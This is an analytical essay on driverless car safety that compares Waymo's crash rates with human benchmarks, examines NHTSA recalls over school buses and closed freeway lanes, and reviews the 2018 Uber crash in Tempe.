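The test is subjective, but Waymo's rate would equal the human one only if a reasonable person would have reported 139, or 45%, of the 308 incidents that the researchers dismissed. Across all companies, company reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of dismissed incidents. If the same share of Waymo's dismissed incidents had counted, its rate would have been about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% lower than the human rate.

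The companies write the descriptions and leave things out. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar test to 2,450 incidents. For 512 incidents, the company's form named a police agency, but the model classified 46% of these as unreportable because the description did not mention the police. A count based on these descriptions is therefore probably too low.

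### The human benchmark

Waymo's own researchers instead add the crashes that human drivers do not report. They start with police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding motorways. To allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police, they divide the human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. They then give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used this approach in a 2025 journal article covering 56.7 million driverless miles, and Waymo has since updated the figures online.

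Comparing the benchmark in Waymo's *Safety Impact* with the human injury rates that Teoh and colleagues calculated shows how much each adjustment matters.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | Teoh and colleagues | The same rate, raised for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
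| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the allowance for unreported crashes accounts for nearly all of the difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high as Teoh and colleagues' after that allowance. The two benchmarks cover different years, but most of this gap probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars operated mainly in the dense city, where crashes are more frequent.

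This may help explain why Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes for Waymo in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. Another possible reason is inconsistency in which crashes count as police-reportable (Streetsblog USA, 2026). In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this figure is based on only two crashes. Waymo's benchmark suits central San Francisco better than a regional average does, but it depends on a model of how risk varies between districts. It also cannot adjust for the time of day, because human mileage data are only available as annual averages.

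Even within the same city, Waymo's cars and human drivers crash on different kinds of roads. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. The human data include fast urban roads, where collisions are more likely to be severe, which favors Waymo in the comparison. The difference in lighting favors the human drivers, because 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of theirs.

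Critics also object to using the average driver as the standard. That average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone, and a Streetsblog USA headline called the human safety bar "way too low". Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare the cars either with people as they drive now or with people driving well. Comparing them with the average driver shows what happens when a driverless taxi replaces a typical driver. Nobody can yet calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

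Newer cars crash less, so part of Waymo's advantage could come from the age of its vehicles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an actuarial paper, summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that tested this with insurance claims from 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with drivers of recent models, it had 86% and 90% fewer. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the difference.

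Liability claims also give some indication of fault, because an insurer normally pays when its customer is responsible. Waymo's crash comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. Counting only those 10 would make Waymo's record look far better, but it would be unfair unless researchers also excluded the human drivers who were not to blame. It could also hide weaknesses in the car's driving, because a car that brakes hard for no good reason and is hit from behind may be legally blameless even though it helped cause the crash.

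### Waymo's record in 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Its published rates and percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 for average drivers, and about 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58. Because there were so few serious crashes, the true reduction in them could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, even if the human benchmark is exactly right.

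Only a large error in the benchmark would reverse these results. With no adjustment for unreported human crashes, the reduction in injury crashes is still about 74%. If the true human rate were half of Waymo's benchmark, the reduction would be about 64%.

The reduction is much larger for some types of crash than for others.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with average drivers | Waymo | Difference |
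|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Running off the road and crossing another car's path at an intersection are typical results of speeding, drinking or looking away, none of which software does. A driver can do much less about being hit from behind. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and the IIHS study suggests that in most of them another driver hit the taxi. In two-vehicle crashes of this type, the other vehicle hit Waymo's car 13 times, and Waymo's car hit the other vehicle twice.

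Jang found a similar pattern across all companies. In the more severe rear-end crashes involving driverless cars, the driverless car struck another vehicle only about once for every eight times it was struck. Human drivers are in each role equally often, because a rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle.

Sudden, unnecessary braking could contribute to this imbalance. If it were common enough to outweigh the cars' other advantages, driverless cars should be hit from behind more often per mile than human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often, although the confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. Unnecessary braking may still be a new kind of failure, but it has not produced a visible excess of rear-end crashes.

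Crashes involving driverless cars also injure fewer people partly because the cars often travel empty, on the way to a passenger or a charger. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 cars had nobody inside. Jang calculated that someone was hurt in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes, compared with 66% of comparable human ones, and that empty cars accounted for about 42% of this gap. The effect on Waymo's main result is probably smaller, since crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82%, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

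This is good evidence that one driverless system makes ordinary city driving safer. The results from IIHS, an insurance comparison and Waymo's own analysis agree, although Waymo supplied the mileage for all three and took part in the insurance work. The effect on a city's total injuries also depends on which trips the taxis replace. At Waymo's reported rates, a taxi could travel more than five times as far as the car it replaced before causing as many injury crashes. But if it replaces a train journey or a walk, it adds car miles and therefore some risk. Teoh and colleagues warn that more traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit.

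### Dusk and turning

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, reached a less favourable result for some conditions. They matched each of 548 Californian accidents involving automated cars with five human-driven vehicle accidents that happened at the same or a similar place, on the same kind of road and at a similar time. They then looked for features more common in one group than in the other.

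Most features were less common in the automated cars' accidents than in human drivers'. The odds that an accident happened in rain were about a third as high, and the odds that it was a broadside collision were about a sixth as high. But the odds that it happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79), and the odds that it happened during a turn were 1.99 times as high (1.42 to 2.78). Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that changing light and shadows interfere with the sensors, and that automated cars hesitate in turns or wrongly predict what other road users will do.

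The study compares accidents with other accidents and does not measure distance driven, so its numbers do not show that automated cars are five times as dangerous as human drivers at dusk. Suppose that human drivers have 100 accidents over a certain distance, 5 of them at dusk, and that automated cars have 20 over the same distance, 4 of them at dusk. The odds that an accident happened at dusk are then 4 to 16 for automated cars and 5 to 95 for human drivers. This gives an odds ratio of 4.75, even though the automated cars had fewer accidents both at dusk and overall.

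The dusk result has another weakness. If each automated car's accident is matched with five human accidents from about the same time of day, the light should usually be similar in all six. The remaining difference could come from loose matching, or from companies and police officers describing the same light differently. In the unmatched data, which also include cars with partial automation, dawn and dusk accounted for 3.5% of the automated and assisted cars' accidents and 4.9% of the human ones. The finding is a good reason to test cars at dusk, but weak evidence of how much danger dusk adds.

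Jang's results appear to contradict the finding on turning. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. This result depends on how accurately the language model classified the crashes, which Jang could check only partly, but it fits the steep fall in Waymo's intersection crashes. Jang also excluded cars with a safety driver and used later data than Abdel-Aty and Ding, whose data run only to June 2023 and include test vehicles.

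Both findings could be right. A car that stops halfway through a turn may avoid crossing someone's path but get hit while stationary. In crashes where one vehicle turned into another's path, Jang found that the driverless car was stationary at impact in 42% of cases, compared with 5% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. If so, excessive caution would replace one type of crash with another that is probably less severe.

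### Companies without a comparable record

Waymo's results do not automatically apply to other driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues identified 50 possibly police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, General Motors' former driverless taxi company, and 10 involving Zoox, which Amazon owns, but they could not calculate a crash rate for either company without mileage. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, also name missing mileage as a central weakness of public crash data. These crash analyses include no comparable independent study of Tesla's driverless service or of Baidu's, which operates mainly in China.

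Older figures suggest that crash rates can differ a good deal between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes in San Francisco over about a million driverless miles by Waymo and three quarters of a million by Cruise. Cruise's crash rate was higher than Waymo's. Automated cars with a safety driver on board crashed about as often as human ride-hail drivers. Both samples were small, and Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023.

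Jang's method needs no mileage data, so it can include every company that reports to NHTSA. Even with Waymo's cars excluded, driverless cars were rarely the striking vehicle in severe rear-end crashes, with a ratio of 0.14 compared with 1 for human drivers, though the interval runs from 0 to 0.45. The method does not measure how often a company's cars crash in total, so a company with a small share of rear-end crashes could still have more crashes of every kind than human drivers.

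### How many miles without a death

Deaths matter most, but they are the hardest outcome to study because they are rare. In 2023, about 1.26 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show that a driverless fleet does better, researchers need enough miles of driving that a record without deaths would be unlikely if the fleet were no safer than human drivers.

If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with no deaths, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

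$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a fleet with no deaths in 50 million miles could still have a true rate as high as 6 deaths per 100 million miles, almost five times the national average of 1.26. To bring the upper limit below that average, the fleet needs about 240 million miles without a death. A single death, even if the fleet was not to blame, raises the requirement to about 376 million miles.

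Waymo has now driven more than 240 million miles, but the rule of three gives a limit of $3/n$ only if nobody has died. The company includes deaths in its category of serious injuries or worse and does not report them separately. It says it does not yet have enough miles to assess deaths alone.

The national rate is also a poor standard for city taxis, because it includes motorways and country roads. In the IIHS study, human drivers on comparable urban roads were involved in fatal crashes 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo had none, which was reassuring but only weak evidence that its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

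A smaller improvement takes far longer to establish. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the national average would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating the difference. By then the company would have replaced the software many times. Waymo combines results from all its software versions, which is reasonable for measuring past benefits, but the average cannot show whether the latest version is worse than the one before.

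The calculation also assumes that deaths are independent of one another, which may not be true in a fleet that shares software. A faulty update could affect every car on the same evening, and hundreds of millions of safe miles driven before the update would be little help in estimating that risk.

### Trouble outside the crash record

Crash rates measure how often a car hits something or is hit, and the harm that follows. If a Waymo taxi stops in a traffic lane and another car hits it, Waymo counts the crash. If two other cars collide while trying to pass the taxi, Waymo's comparison excludes the crash, because police data do not normally count a vehicle that made no contact. The two human drivers do appear in the police data that researchers use to build the human benchmark.

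If a driverless taxi stops in the road and delays an ambulance, and a patient dies because help arrived late, the death does not appear in the taxi's crash record. A car that stops whenever it is unsure may therefore have very few crashes per mile, even if it blocks fire engines from leaving their station.

The reports suggest that individual automated cars recover poorly from crashes. In Jang's collection, only the automated car needed a tow after 791 crashes, while the other vehicle did after 159. Physical damage does not explain the difference, since the automated car was usually stationary when someone else hit it. Operators tow a car that cannot resume driving by itself, even when a person could have driven it home. Driverless cars may therefore be better than people at avoiding crashes but worse at continuing to drive after a minor one.

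A crash rate per mile, like reliability figures for single cars, does not show correlated failures, such as a whole fleet stopping in a power cut. To detect them, a regulator would need the time, place and duration of each stop, but NHTSA's crash reports do not include this information for stops without a crash.

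## Recalls and repeated repairs: how opacity shows in regulators' files

A driverless taxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to its company's crash rate. The regulator may still learn of it through a police citation, a video on the news or a recall. In a recall, a maker notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and corrects it in every affected vehicle. For a driverless fleet, the correction is usually a software update that doesn't require a garage visit. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed at least five recalls over cars that ignored traffic rules or drove into places they should have avoided. For two of the faults, similar incidents continued after an update. Repeated repairs would be expected if engineers could not tell why their software behaves as it does, but they can have other causes.

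### Opacity to users, engineers and regulators

Opacity depends on the person as well as the machine. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if someone could follow its workings, but it has too many connections to check or a new version replaces it before they finish reviewing it. It is opaque in principle if nobody could follow its workings, for example because nobody can tell which parts of the program came from people and which from the training data. They write mainly about military systems and consider large trained networks opaque in both ways.

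Passengers cannot see why a driverless car behaves as it does. Elliot Slade, who was in a Waymo that entered a closed freeway lane near San Francisco in May 2026, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a merge. A passenger cannot tell from such behaviour whether the software has missed the cones or is avoiding something else. A police officer directing traffic has a similar problem, because no driver can nod to confirm that the car will wait.

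Engineers can read a hand-written rule, such as "stay stopped while the stop arm is out", and see when it applies. A learned function consists of millions of numbers, none of which stands for a stop arm, so engineers find out what it does mostly by running it on examples. If it fails at one arrangement of cones, they can add similar scenes to the training data and check that the new version handles them. The new version may still fail with barrels or wider gaps, because software that does well on familiar scenes can fail under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those in its training data. Engineers can, however, replay a recorded failure and change one detail at a time until the car behaves correctly.

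End-to-end driving models make this diagnosis harder. Engineers have traditionally divided driving software into parts that detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. Even if each part is a trained network, people can interpret and check its output. After a car drives through some cones, they can see whether the software missed the cones or detected them and planned badly. An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking. It may cope better with scenes that nobody anticipated, because no programmer had to decide in advance what information one part should pass to the next. But engineers lose the intermediate outputs they used to check, and they cannot repair the planner alone. They retrain the network, which may also change how it drives in unrelated scenes.

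Some developers also train such models to output detected objects or written explanations. These outputs help only if the path depends on them, and they can be wrong, as when SimLingo named cars that did not exist.

Regulators depend on Waymo for recordings, software versions and mileage, much of which the company treats as trade secrets. A failure that Waymo's engineers understand can therefore remain opaque to NHTSA.

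### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA began investigating Waymo on 17 October 2025, after media reports that one of its cars in Atlanta had driven around such a bus while children were getting off. The agency estimated the fleet at 2,000 cars in its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo later counted 3,067 cars with the affected software, so the estimate was probably about a third too low.

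Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing of 10 December (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The software already included functions that keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and drove the car on to clear the path while the stop arm was still out.

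The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such incidents, and the corrected software reached all the cars between 5 and 17 November. The software was therefore only partly opaque to its engineers, who could explain the failure within weeks but had not foreseen that new predictions would combine with an old courtesy function to cause it.

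The regulator knew much less. On 24 November, a week after the update had reached the last car, Topka (2025), who heads NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had developed a fix. By then, Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving while pupils travel to and from school.

The district also reported incidents after the updates began, including five in November and one on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Some of the November incidents may have involved cars that did not yet have the new software.

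A later case had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes it. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. The car sent the company's remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

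The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause. According to its account so far, the software stopped correctly and a person gave the wrong answer, although the question suggests that the software had not confidently recognised the signals. Wood and Rebera argue that human judgement can make up for much of what people don't know about an opaque system. They also warn that a person in the loop may understand too little to intervene well. An agent in another state answering a yes-or-no question seems a good example.

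On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 cars to determine whether Waymo's software fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), on the website Bot Mutiny, states that the total number of incidents is confidential.

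That majority is weaker evidence than it seems because the period after the update was much longer. The update was completed about nine weeks after the faulty release reached most cars, and the query came nearly 51 weeks after that. If all the earlier incidents fell in those nine weeks, the weekly rate could have dropped by 80% and most incidents would still have come after the update. School holidays effectively shorten the later period, while the growing fleet effectively lengthens it.

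Waymo told reporters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If the incidents also stopped by the end of March, all those after the November update happened within about 19 weeks. The weekly rate in that period was then at least nearly half the rate before the update. In that case, the update only partly fixed the problem, and much of the progress came from the company's later improvements.

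The published counts differ because they measure different things. Waymo linked 12 citations to the August software, all from 25 September to 14 November 2025. The Austin district documented 19 incidents, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. NHTSA's query lists eight citations from Austin, and Bot Mutiny could not explain how these relate to the 19 incidents. The bus in the January incident carried cameras that film passing cars, so a district without such cameras would probably document fewer incidents.

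### Closed freeway lanes

NHTSA had already noted Waymo's trouble with roadworks during an investigation that began in May 2024. NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) put the fleet at 444 cars at that time. The agency closed the case after two recalls and further software changes, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The updates helped the cars detect chains and gates across their path, which they had been hitting.

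In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway roadworks. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet learns of closures and responds to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars and installed new software in all of them by 29 June, as it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

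Waymo attributed its cars' entries into construction zones in May to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Perhaps some cars failed for one reason and some for the other, or perhaps the engineers could not tell. Waymo left the report form's separate space for the cause of the defect blank. The new software was supposed to recognise roadworks better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in them. Slowing down is useful even if nobody knows why the car entered.

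Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises recall report 26E-086, which lists eight such entries between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", wording that suggests the update was meant more to keep cars away from closures than to help them recognise one. A few days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had coned off.

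In mid-November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited three entries into construction zones near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and a car that tried to pass a police cruiser that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for hand signals.

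The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Another press report gave 3,871, a figure its writer probably took from the June recall, which had the same number. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from its cars entering closed lanes and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

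Counting cars may overstate the number of separate problems. In the spring filing, 12 of the 13 entries date from just two days. If several cars met the same badly marked closure, they may all have made the same mistake, which would be a small case of correlated failure. An engineer diagnosing the problem would count the seven cars of 18 May as one or two failures, although the road workers behind the cones were exposed to all seven.

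### Floods and hand signals

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mile-per-hour speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed the car and drove on. Waymo could describe this faulty response in one sentence of its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 cars.

Waymo narrowed the ODD the same day. It changed its maps and weather controls to keep the cars away from fast roads where and when the risk of flooding was higher. NHTSA treated this as an interim remedy and told Waymo to describe the final one. The restriction makes a dangerous failure less likely, but it also reduces how much of the city the service covers in heavy rain.

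Claims Journal reports that the hand-signal recall followed a collision in which a Waymo followed a police officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. A human driver told to wait will normally keep waiting if a lorry hides the officer, because the instruction still holds. To do the same, software has to recognise the gesture, store it, and determine when the instruction has ended. Waymo finished this update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

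### Other reasons why failures repeat

A larger fleet will have more failures even if its software stays the same. If $N$ cars each meet $e$ stopped school buses a month and pass a bus illegally with probability $p$, the expected number of failures is

$$N \times e \times p$$

If 2,000 cars each meet 5 buses a month and fail in one of every 1,000 encounters, there are 10 failures a month. If, after an update, 4,000 cars each meet 8 buses a month and fail in one of every 2,000 encounters, there are 16. Monthly failures have risen by 60%, although each encounter is half as risky.

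Waymo's recalls covered 3,067 cars in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026, an increase of 46%. The additional cars could account for some of the later school-bus incidents. Between the June and November recalls, the number of cars covered rose by only 16%, too little to explain why cars were entering closed lanes again unless each car also drove much more on freeways.

NHTSA has requested most of the data needed to tell the explanations apart. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked Waymo how often each car had met a stopped school bus and which software version was running in each incident. It also asked for recordings of any remote assistance, details of how the company chooses roads to map, and a brief explanation of each decision that led to a possible violation. Where video could not explain the car's behaviour, Waymo had to add views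 of what the software had detected and planned.

| Possible reason for repeated failures | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|
| More cars or more driving | More failures in total, but no more per encounter |
| Errors in maps or closure data | Failures cluster at closures missing from the car's map |
| An incomplete fix | The same cause recurs in cars with the new software |
| Varied, rare scenes | Old causes disappear and new ones replace them |
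| Mistakes by remote staff | Failures follow wrong answers to the car's questions |
| Opacity to engineers | Engineers cannot predict which altered scenes will cause a failure |

Several of these can be true at once. Rare scenes and opacity are especially hard to separate, because engineers who could read a learned function like a rule could work out how the car would handle a rare scene before it met one. A developer could measure opacity more directly by asking its engineers to write down, before a test, which of a hundred altered roadworks scenes the software will fail. If their predictions are hardly better than guesses, they do not understand the software well, even if it rarely fails. The same test would show how much understanding a company loses when it moves to an end-to-end model.

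The school-bus file is better evidence of opacity to the regulator than to engineers, who traced the original fault quickly. The closed-lane file is stronger evidence of opacity to engineers. Waymo changed its procedures in the spring and its software in June and November, but cars still drove past cones. Missing map data can explain why a car reaches a closure unexpectedly, but not why it then drives through the cones. However, the Phoenix cars passed signs and the Bay Area cars passed cones, so each repair may have worked in the situations it was meant for. We would need to know the cause of each autumn entry to tell which explanation is right.

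Waymo's cars have probably encountered enough school buses for the company to judge its own repairs. By the rule of three, about 3,000 encounters without a failure would show that a repaired car fails at fewer than one school bus in 1,000. A fleet of this size would reach that number once each car had met one bus. Outsiders cannot do this calculation while the numbers of encounters and incidents are both confidential.

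### One update for every car

Fleet-wide repair improves resilience, mainly the kind that Woods calls sustained adaptability. Waymo had corrected all 3,067 cars 56 days after the first known school-bus incident, and it imposed the flood restrictions on the whole fleet within a day. An ordinary recall depends on thousands of owners bringing in their cars. Waymo owns its fleet, so it was able to finish the repair before filing the school-bus recall.

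Nothing comparable exists for human drivers. Police can fine the five people who passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, but the fines will not change how anyone drives in Atlanta. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, and a company can reasonably ask for that comparison. A driverless fleet that starts with a worse record at school buses could do better than human drivers after a few good updates, and every new car would start with the corrected software.

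Updates can spread faults in the same way. The August release introduced a fault into thousands of cars, and each later version may do something similar. Frequent releases also leave less time for review, which adds to what Wood and Rebera call opacity in practice. Companies limit the danger by updating a few cars first and watching them. Yet the August software took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet, and the first known incident came afterwards, on 22 September. A gradual release reveals a fault only if the first few cars encounter the situation that triggers it and someone is checking how they behave.

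## Accident investigations: protective functions that caused harm

Recall files usually describe a fault and its repair in a few paragraphs, but after a death or serious injury, investigators may reconstruct the accident second by second from the vehicle's data. They have done this for an Uber test car in Arizona and a Cruise driverless taxi in San Francisco. In both cases, functions that engineers had added to prevent harm contributed to it, and investigators found no broken sensor or failed computer.

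### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents even if every part is well made and well maintained. He thought this likely in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Coupling is tight when one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to step in. A nuclear power station has both properties, while a university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so a problem in one department rarely stops the others.

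In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), MIT engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a control problem. Accidents happen when a system's controls don't adequately enforce safety constraints, such as "the car must not move while someone is underneath it". Every controller, whether a person or a computer, acts on a model of what it controls. If the model is wrong, the controller can cause harm while working as designed. One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its software probably registered the jolt of the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines during the descent.

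Perrow considered such accidents inevitable in some systems and thought society should abandon the most dangerous of those systems. Leveson believes that designers can find and remove most of the dangerous interactions. Perrow's theory is hard to test, because almost any system looks complex and tightly coupled after an accident. It helps to ask how hard it would have been to prevent the accident by changing the design.

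### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 72 km/h with a safety driver at the wheel. The woman wore dark clothes and crossed under street lights, well away from any pedestrian crossing. She had taken methamphetamine, which may have affected her judgement.

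The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 metres away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
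| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It predicted that she would stay where she was or, when it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, follow the lane she was in. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

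The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake immediately. Uber had added a one-second delay, called action suppression, before any very hard or abrupt braking because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The safety driver could also take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, as it did in Tempe.

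The Volvo's own emergency braking could have acted as a backup, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Turning off Volvo's system prevented those conflicts but removed capabilities that Uber's software did not fully replace.

Uber relied on the safety driver to cover these gaps. In the autumn of 2017, the company cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, after installing a tablet that made it easier to log events. The safety driver in Tempe was streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment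 and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. Such a driver would probably have avoided her or hit her more slowly. Judging by the simulator experiments at Leeds, a conscientious supervisor might have reacted a little later than someone driving by hand, but would still have had a good chance of doing the same.

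Removing the one-second delay, the most striking of Uber's design choices, would have made little difference by itself. The car would still have slowed only gently, because it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. If Uber had also allowed it to brake just to soften an impact, the car would still have hit her at about 50 km/h instead of 63, because another rule limited how quickly the braking force could build up. With the higher limit Uber adopted later, the speed would have been about 35 km/h. These figures assume the brakes respond instantly.

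Volvo's emergency braking system might have done much better. Volvo simulated the Tempe crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. That is generous, because none of the four cars AAA tested on a dark track in 2019 braked at all. But the road in Tempe had street lights, and Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got similar results when it recreated the crash with a real XC90 and a dummy.

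Uber fixed most of these weaknesses within nine months. It changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to account for people crossing the road anywhere. Uber also removed the delay, changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and put a second person back in each car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the September 2018 software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

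The speed of these repairs suggests that the accident was not inevitable. The danger was also foreseeable, since Uber trained its safety drivers to deal with pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Leveson's account fits better, because nobody had checked that the software, the brakes and the driver would together protect such a pedestrian. Uber resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 40 km/h. Two years later, it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer.

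### False alarms and missed hazards

Uber used the delay to try to balance the risk of missing real hazards against the risk of braking unnecessarily, a trade-off in all automatic braking. Unnecessary braking can itself be dangerous. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many followed unnecessary braking.

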